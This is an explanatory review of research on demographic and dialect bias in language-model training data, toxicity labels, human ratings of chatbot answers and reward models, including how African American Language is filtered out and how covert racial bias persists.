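Together, the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Subject matter had larger effects on individual articles. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter would favour pupils in richer areas whatever the cause of their higher scores. Part of the cause may be that they write more about national politics, since the comparison of schools did not adjust for subject.

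The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored about as well as those from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays tended to score below fan fiction.

Lucy and colleagues found similar differences by occupation. When they used a copy of the same classifier to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of correspondents' pages remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five of the classifiers and language models used to judge quality. Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations', even on the same topic. The researchers had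 expected the opposite, because organisations have editors to polish their text. Companies' pages were shorter and more repetitive.

Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, is another common step. It could remove more of some groups' writing than others', for example if communities share texts by reposting them, but none of the studies described here measured whose writing it removes. Lucy and colleagues also tested each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row, so it is unknown how much of any group's writing the filters remove together.

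Developers accept these losses because filtered text usually produces a better model for the same amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when computing power is plentiful. They trained models of different sizes on their Common Crawl sample and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers) eventually predicted new text best when trained on the whole unfiltered sample. The researchers extrapolated to a large Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that unfiltered text could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, far more than any training run has used so far.

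If that estimate holds, developers may eventually be able to train a capable model on text from a broad range of writers. However, the experiments do not show that unfiltered text would make a model fairer, because the researchers measured how well models predicted mostly edited or educational English. Dropping the filters would restore text written by home inspectors, but it would also bring back hate speech and pornography.

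### African American Language in 12 collections

C4's blocklist removed many pages that a classifier linked to African American Language (AAL). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier to look for AAL in 12 collections of text for training language models. The classifier was trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places where they were posted. It estimates how likely a text is to belong to each of four varieties of English, and the researchers counted a document as AAL if AAL was the most likely. Their results for some of the collections are below, along with those for FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages they used as a baseline.

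| Collection | Documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2, at the top, is relatively lightly filtered. Its figure comes from a sample and is uncertain, because the paper's counts for that sample (684,099 of 176 million documents) would give 0.39% instead.

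Deas and colleagues compare these shares with US demographics and call African American Language (AAL) underrepresented everywhere. Population share is a rough benchmark, because not all African Americans speak AAL and those who do may write differently from how they talk. But the shares are so small that a more careful benchmark would hardly change the conclusion. The blocklist explains only part of the shortage. By this study's counts, it removed 37% of the AAL documents from C4, but AAL would make up just 0.11% of C4 without it. Most of the missing AAL was already absent from the pages that passed C4's other filters.

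The classifier's errors seriously weaken these counts. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the flagged texts from C4 and found AAL features in fewer than half. Their agreement with the classifier fell as the probability it assigned rose, from 44.7% of texts at 0.5–0.6 to 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without AAL features were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne, and one was in Hawaiian Creole. If only two in five flagged documents in C4 contain AAL, the true share is nearer 0.03% than 0.07%, unless the classifier also misses many AAL documents. It may, because it was trained on tweets and most web pages are written differently.

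Even the genuine features of African American Language (AAL) often came from unusual writing. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip-hop song. Some matches may be coincidences, since eight tokens is only about six words, but the researchers would also have missed some songs because they had no complete collection of lyrics. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written. Others were company posts that imitated AAL to sell things, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below."

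A model that learns African American Language (AAL) from lyrics and advertisements may acquire a caricature of it. The annotators judged that 24.5% of the texts they rated from C4 reinforced a stereotype and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a model to produce. Both percentages are weak evidence because the annotators' agreement was low, with a kappa of −0.021 for stereotypes, slightly worse than chance, and 0.188 for appropriateness. They agreed far more on whether a text contained AAL features (0.747), so the low kappas probably reflect real differences of opinion about what counts as a stereotype.

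Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. From RedPajama-v2, they took 235,490 texts that a classifier rated at least 80% likely to be African American Language (AAL), and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the mainstream texts higher scores, making those texts more likely to be kept. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia does not always disadvantage AAL.

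This result may partly reflect the classifier's mistakes. In C4, the annotators had confirmed AAL features in less than a third of the texts above 80%, and a good filter should reject lists of search terms. The mainstream texts were also longer on average, 785 words or tokens against 510, and most quality filters favour length. A second test avoided the classifier's mistakes by using texts from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations between AAL speakers than song lyrics or tweets. Natural speech therefore does fairly well when it reaches the filters, but people rarely post transcripts of it online. Developers who want more of it in a training dataset would have to collect it, ideally with the speakers' agreement.

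### American English as the default

AAL is rare in these collections partly because it is mainly a spoken variety. Standard British English has no such disadvantage, but it is also in the minority. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, some differing in spelling and others in vocabulary. For each pair they counted both forms in six collections and calculated

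P(American) = American count / (American count + British count).

| Collection | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| RefinedWeb | 77.3% | 68.4% |
| Dolma | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| RedPajama | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Wikipedia | 72.9% | 61.4% |

A second method compared how common short phrases are in American and British books, which also captures differences in grammar. It put the American share of the six collections between 72% and 80%. In a test on 1,500 news passages, it correctly distinguished American from British text 93% of the time.

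The spelling counts probably exaggerate the gap a little, because one of the contrasts is between -ize and -ise, and some British publishers use -ize. It is also unclear what share would be fair. Compared with everyone who writes English, the collections probably lean towards American forms, since schools and governments in India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries use British conventions. Compared with only the United States and the United Kingdom, 75% is less than the American share of the combined population, because the United States has about five times as many people.

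American forms are also more common in the data used after pre-training, when developers train a model on example instructions, conversations and people's preferences between answers. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 21 public datasets of this kind and found 28.9 million uses of the paired words, 76.2% of them American. The American share was between 65% and 90% in every dataset. The models they tested also predicted American forms better than British ones in otherwise identical text. They mostly wrote American English unless a user asked for British, and some did not switch completely even then.

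The predominance of American spelling in web text is a purely implicit bias, since no reader would find anything wrong with a page that uses the spelling "color". It is mild compared with the loss of a dialect, because British spellings are still common enough for a model to learn. The main harm is that people who use other spellings have to correct the output or adapt to it.

### When a model acquires stereotypes

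Filters determine which text goes into a model's training data, and researchers can track what the model learns from that text during training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved at different points in training. Many came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish both the checkpoints and the training text.

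The researchers gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences from two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype (Italy is full of "lazy" people) and the other reverses it (Italy is full of "diligent" people). The bias score is based on how often the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has one billion parameters, the score rose most steeply within the first 6.82% of pre-training, while the model was acquiring basic language skills. It then stayed roughly level. Later training on instructions and preferences raised it slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. By one measure, preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 8.9% in Meta's Llama 3.2.

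To connect the scores with the data, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). In its simplest form, the calculation for the Italian example is

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent).

The overall frequency of the word "Italy" cancels out. If it appears in 2% of the passages that contain "lazy" and 1% of those that contain "diligent", ΔPMI is ln 2, or about 0.7, and the text associates "Italy" more strongly with "lazy", as the stereotype does. The researchers estimated ΔPMI from samples of each model's training text and checked whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference for pairs with a higher ΔPMI, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no such correlation before training. From the 2,000th step onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, on both tests.

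This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from the text they are trained on. An untrained model has no associations, and those it develops follow the co-occurrences in its training text. The timing also makes it unlikely that later training on human preferences is the main source. Dodge and colleagues had found a cruder link in C4. A question-answering model built on T5 tended to favour Jewish people over Arabs when a question gave no grounds for choosing between them. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab". They noted that they had not shown that this difference caused the model's bias.

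### Whether different data would remove the bias

A correlation with the training text does not tell a developer how much to change, or which text. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their data recipe, such as which websites it included or how strict its quality filter was. The models had broadly similar patterns of bias. Leaving out Reddit, a discussion site, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The results of mixing two collections, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, were also erratic:

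| Share of DCLM-Baseline in the mixture | StereoSet bias score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

A stricter quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another.

Chance could account for many of these differences. Across ten smaller models trained on identical data but from different random starting points, overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19.44 points. The researchers compared recipes using one model for each, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that two recipes differ in bias.

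The 25 recipes are different selections of ordinary English text, mostly from the web, and none was designed to reduce stereotypes. They may all contain the same associations. Their similar scores could mean that the bias comes from patterns nearly all web text shares, or that models exaggerate even a slight imbalance. Yahia and colleagues recommend fighting bias during pre-training, which is reasonable given how early it appears, but they did not test a method for doing so. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

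Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, removed sentences that stated stereotypes and evened out how often groups appeared by adding copies of sentences with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. These steps reduced both explicit and implicit bias in the text. But existing models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not consistently do better on tests of bias after further training on the cleaned text.

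The result suggests that cleaner data will not necessarily produce a fairer model. It does not show that cleaning is useless, because these models had already finished pre-training on ordinary text and had presumably learned their stereotypes there. Görge and colleagues also point out that further training on any text can change a model's bias scores, so a fair comparison requires giving another model the same extra training on the original version. The decisive experiment would be to pre-train two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on a version with the associations removed, and repeat this from several random starting points. This would be expensive, and it would be difficult to edit billions of pages without damaging the information they contain about the world.

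### Unpublished training data

Leading AI companies do not publish the text they use to train their main models. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose writing is in such text never consented to its use or do not know about it. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3. They included open collections that imitate commercial ones. This is a sensible substitute, but a company may have bought other text, transcribed speech or replaced the filters that researchers criticise.

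Outsiders can test a commercial model's answers for stereotypes or for how well it handles AAL, but they cannot count co-occurrences in its training text, as Yahia and colleagues did for OLMo 2 and Pythia, or find out whose pages its filters rejected. Even releasing the final dataset would not show whose pages were rejected, because those pages would not be in it. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist only because they rebuilt the collection without it.

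## Human ratings of toxicity and of chatbot answers

Developers pay people to judge whether comments are abusive and which of two chatbot answers is better, because web text doesn't include these judgments. They use the ratings as labels to train toxicity detectors, which websites use to find abusive comments, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

Developers usually build a toxicity dataset by having several crowdworkers mark each comment as toxic or not, then combining the answers into one label for a classifier to predict. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined a detector trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion.

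### Identity words

Early versions of the Wikipedia detector gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At these rates, a collection of 100,000 comments would have 9,600 toxic ones, of which

0.03 × 9,600 = 288

contain "gay". The word would appear in 500 comments altogether, so 58% of the comments containing it would be toxic, six times the usual rate. A classifier with so few harmless examples can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The same calculation gives roughly 48% for "queer" and 38% for "homosexual", but 6% for "heterosexual".

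This can happen even if the raters make no mistakes. All 288 labels could be correct, because people do use "gay" in insults. The remedy is to add harmless examples to the collection of 100,000. Another 2,500 harmless comments containing "gay" would bring the toxic share of comments with that word down to the usual 9.6%.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the most affected words. They tested the detector on artificial sentences such as "I hate all…", completed with different identity words. Its AUC, the accuracy measure used for the skin-cancer models, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the AUC on the artificial sentences to 0.946, so the choice of passages mattered more than the amount of text.

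### Dialect in Twitter datasets

Raters may also judge one group's writing more harshly than another's. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for bias against African American Language (AAL) in two widely used Twitter datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with the classifier that Deas and colleagues later used on web text. The estimated probability of AAL correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

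The researchers then trained a toxicity classifier on each dataset. A false alarm here is a tweet that the classifier labeled offensive or abusive but the raters did not.

| | AAL tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms for "offensive", smaller dataset | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| False alarms for "abusive", larger dataset | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy, smaller dataset | 94.3% | 87.5% |
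| Overall accuracy, larger dataset | 81.4% | 82.7% |

In the smaller dataset, the classifier was more accurate on AAL despite the false alarms, probably because the raters had labelled most AAL tweets as offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that the classifier worked better for AAL.

On a separate collection of ordinary tweets, the first classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for AAL and 18.5% for white-aligned English. Zhang and colleagues probably drew on this result when they stated that crowdworkers marked AAL tweets as offensive nearly twice as often. If so, their statement needs correcting, because the figures are a classifier's predictions for tweets with different content, not people's ratings of tweets with the same meaning. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber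 trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets in 2019, and all five classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often in AAL.

The correlations alone do not show that the raters were biased. The makers of the smaller dataset started from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms, some of which AAL speakers also use without hostility. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier could learn a false link between AAL and abuse even from perfect labels.

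Sap and colleagues tested the raters directly by collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets from three groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAL tweets.

| Information given to the raters | Could offend someone | Offends the rater |
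|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

This is good evidence that the labels depend on what raters know about the author as well as on the words. It does not show which ratings are right. Some raters may have understood the tweets better, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. About three-quarters of the raters were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also strengthen raters' prejudices.

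### Raters' beliefs

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts. Five were in African American Language (AAL), five contained swearing, and five expressed prejudice against Black people, such as a complaint that there is no white history month. The raters then answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale that measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

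People who scored higher on this measure of racist beliefs were much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the measure accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. For the posts in AAL, the correlation was only 0.09, so the measure accounted for less than 1% of the variation. None of the beliefs significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAL posts.

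In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. Raters who were more conservative found posts in AAL somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between racist beliefs and finding AAL offensive fell just short of statistical significance. The findings on anti-Black posts are far stronger than those on AAL, though the paper's abstract gives both equal prominence.

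Black and white raters in the first experiment did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAL, though only about 80 participants were Black, too few to rule out a small difference. Hiring more Black raters may therefore do less to correct such labels than expected. Asking raters about their beliefs would reveal more about how they label racist posts than recording only their race.

The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in such beliefs (0.17). The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers describe this part as a pilot study.

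### Majority votes

Most toxicity datasets keep only one label per post, which discards any record of how raters disagreed. For example, if two of ten raters speak African American Language and rate a post differently from the other eight, a single label doesn't show that difference.

| Post | Non-speakers who call it toxic | AAL speakers who call it toxic | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting in AAL | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Toxic |
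| Violent threat | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | Toxic |
| Veiled insult to AAL speakers | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | Not toxic |
| Remark about the weather | 0 of 8 | 0 of 2 | Not toxic |

A classifier trained on the final column is taught to label the greeting toxic, like the threat, and the insult non-toxic, like the post about the weather. The two AAL speakers agree with each other every time, but the majority outvotes them on the greeting and the insult, where their knowledge of AAL matters. Storing the share of "toxic" votes would distinguish all four posts, with 60% for the greeting, 100% for the threat, 40% for the insult and 0% for the weather. Showing that the AAL speakers were the ones who disagreed would also require keeping each person's rating and some information about the rater.

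With few raters, the majority label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. If 40% of all potential raters would call a post toxic, three raters chosen at random will produce a "toxic" majority 35% of the time. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends training models to predict the range of people's ratings, and publishing raters' attitudes and demographics with a dataset.

### Errors and reasonable differences

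Some disagreement between raters is error, and a dataset that keeps every rating includes the careless ones. When Sap and colleagues collected new ratings in 2019 without giving raters information about dialect, the ratings correlated with the original labels at 0.59 in the smaller dataset but only 0.33 in the larger one. Part of the mismatch comes from differently worded questions. Asking the same people to rate some posts twice would help separate inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion.

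Dialect classifiers also make mistakes. In one collection of tweets, the estimated probability of AAL had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether the authors described themselves as African American, though a perfect correlation was unlikely because not all African Americans use AAL. The classifier relies on vocabulary, and the words it associates with AAL include swear words and a reclaimed slur, so part of its correlation with "offensive" may reflect swearing rather than dialect. But the bias also appears without the dialect classifier. For tweets by people who had stated their race, the average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

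Different ratings of the same words can also be reasonable. For example, a rater who knows who wrote a reclaimed slur has good reason to change the label. A children's website might want to remove swearing in every dialect, while a forum for adults might not. A single "toxic" label cannot suit both sites, and a detector that receives only the text has no information about who is speaking to whom.

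### People who rate chatbot answers

To train a chatbot, developers often show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If 73% of raters prefer answer A, its best-fitting score is about 1 higher than the other answer's. If raters split evenly, the scores are equal, whether everyone is indifferent or two equally large groups strongly prefer opposite answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Other methods train the chatbot directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

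Little public information exists about who makes these comparisons. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one exception, because it links each rating to the rater's background and stated preferences. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, were paid to talk to 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though they were encouraged to raise personal values and controversial issues, and rated the answers in 8,011 conversations.

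The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people from Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. The topic also affected the ranking, with some models doing better on controversial questions than on everyday ones.

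The researchers then simulated letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everyone. When 100 white people chose, average satisfaction in the full US sample was at least as high as when 100 people from the full sample chose, but non-white people were less satisfied. No model pleased everyone. People chose the most popular model over three others at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

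PRISM is more varied than most preference datasets, but its participants were English-speaking online workers who were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models' answers were limited to about 50 words, so the rankings may not apply to longer answers.

### Reward models and dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used automatic rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. A reward model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the translated text, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the prompt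 was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored the original English higher than the translations, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. But when Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored AAL significantly higher, six scored mainstream English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human-written texts were mostly tweets without prompts, unlike the material that reward models usually score. Still, the translations are a plausible cause of the different results. They contain odd spellings such as "deh" for "the", and the dialect classifier gave them an average AAL probability of only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL, so the models may have been giving lower scores to strange text more than to AAL.

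The reward models preferred answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language (AAL). Some users may share this preference. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The models' lower accuracy on AAL text is harder to defend, because a reward model should recognise a safe or helpful answer in any dialect. The researchers suggest that a shortage of AAL in preference datasets contributes to this gap, but they did not test this by retraining a reward model on more AAL.

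*The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found no uniform penalty for AAL. Eight of ten reward models gave significantly different average scores to matching texts in AAL and standard English, but each model scored AAL higher on some tasks and standard English higher on others. One developer's reward models scored standard English 0.41 higher on average with a basic version of Llama 8B, but scored AAL 0.19 higher with a version already trained to follow instructions. Such inconsistent scores will not reliably correct a bias that a chatbot acquired from web text.

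Reward models' scores can also depend on the identity of the person in a prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a reward model scored the same answer after prompts that differed only in a stated race or sex. Scores averaged about 0.24 higher when the prompt specified white or male. This constant bonus may do little harm in a common training method that compares only answers to the same prompt, because it cancels out. However, the model also scored answers higher when they were written for the particular version of the prompt. That bonus does not cancel out, so training would reward a chatbot for adapting its answers to a person's race or sex.

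Language models used in place of human raters also show dialect bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations as raters. All 19 rated texts in AAL as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 18 rated AAL as more toxic. On the study's own scales, the average gap was 0.77 for professional tone but only 0.09 for toxicity. Models trained on such ratings can learn the same bias.

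### Overt and covert bias after feedback training

Human feedback has made chatbots less likely to express open prejudice, but the improvement may not extend to subtler cues. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared overt bias, which appears when a prompt names African Americans, with covert bias, which appears when a prompt contains only a text in AAL. They gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAL and one in standard English, followed by a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be". For each adjective they compared the probabilities:

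log [ P(adjective after AAL) / P(adjective after standard English) ].

If a model gave "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAL tweet and 0.2% after the other, the result would be log 1.5, or about 0.4. The researchers averaged these results over many tweets and prompts. They also rated how favourable the adjectives with the strongest associations in each model were, on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

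| Cue in the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| AAL text only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The adjectives became much more favourable for prompts that named the group, but the small change for AAL text could be due to chance. The paper's claim that feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy is therefore correct only in the sense that overt bias decreased while covert bias stayed about the same. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than feedback.

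Hofmann and colleagues also found covert bias in hypothetical trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence. Across the models tested, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the statement was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the results.

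Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for chatbots. Their prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. With two groups and two kinds of words, the score is

bias = share of group A's words that fit its stereotype + share of group B's words that fit its stereotype − 1.

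In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them arts or humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. Its bias score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. Across eight models, the researchers found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet on an existing test of explicit bias, GPT-4 had correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the questions that gave no grounds for choosing between groups.

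The journal article *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) reported its largest racial bias scores for the words "black" and "dark", which also name colours with negative associations. Scores were lower for African and Arab names, and Asian and Hispanic names showed no significant bias. The more extreme scores may therefore overstate bias against people. The task also forces a choice, so even a slight leaning can decide every word. Bias also appeared in decisions. When GPT-4 had to recommend one candidate for an executive job and another for a secretarial job, it more often gave the secretarial job to the Black candidate.

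One explanation is that feedback training teaches models to avoid the subject of race without removing the stereotypes. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that such training can increase implicit bias by making models less likely to recognise references to race. A model that treats "black" only as a colour is unlikely to apply its training against racial stereotypes.

More recent tests find similar biases, though not in every model. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models predicted standard English more easily, even after a passage in AAL. But when they had to choose a continuation for such a passage, Gemma 3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time, while Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time. This measures a default towards standard English, which is not necessarily a negative view of AAL speakers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies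 Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge the writers of matching tweets and found more bias when the two tweets appeared together. Preference data also consist of side-by-side comparisons, but the experiment did not test whether these increase bias in human raters.

These experiments used finished models, so they provide only indirect evidence about training data. GPT-3 already had negative associations with AAL before OpenAI introduced human feedback, which suggests these associations came from web text. The study of training checkpoints also found that stereotypes develop mainly during pre-training. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that feedback leaves covert bias in place because common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of AAL and standard English equally. They did not test this by adding such examples.
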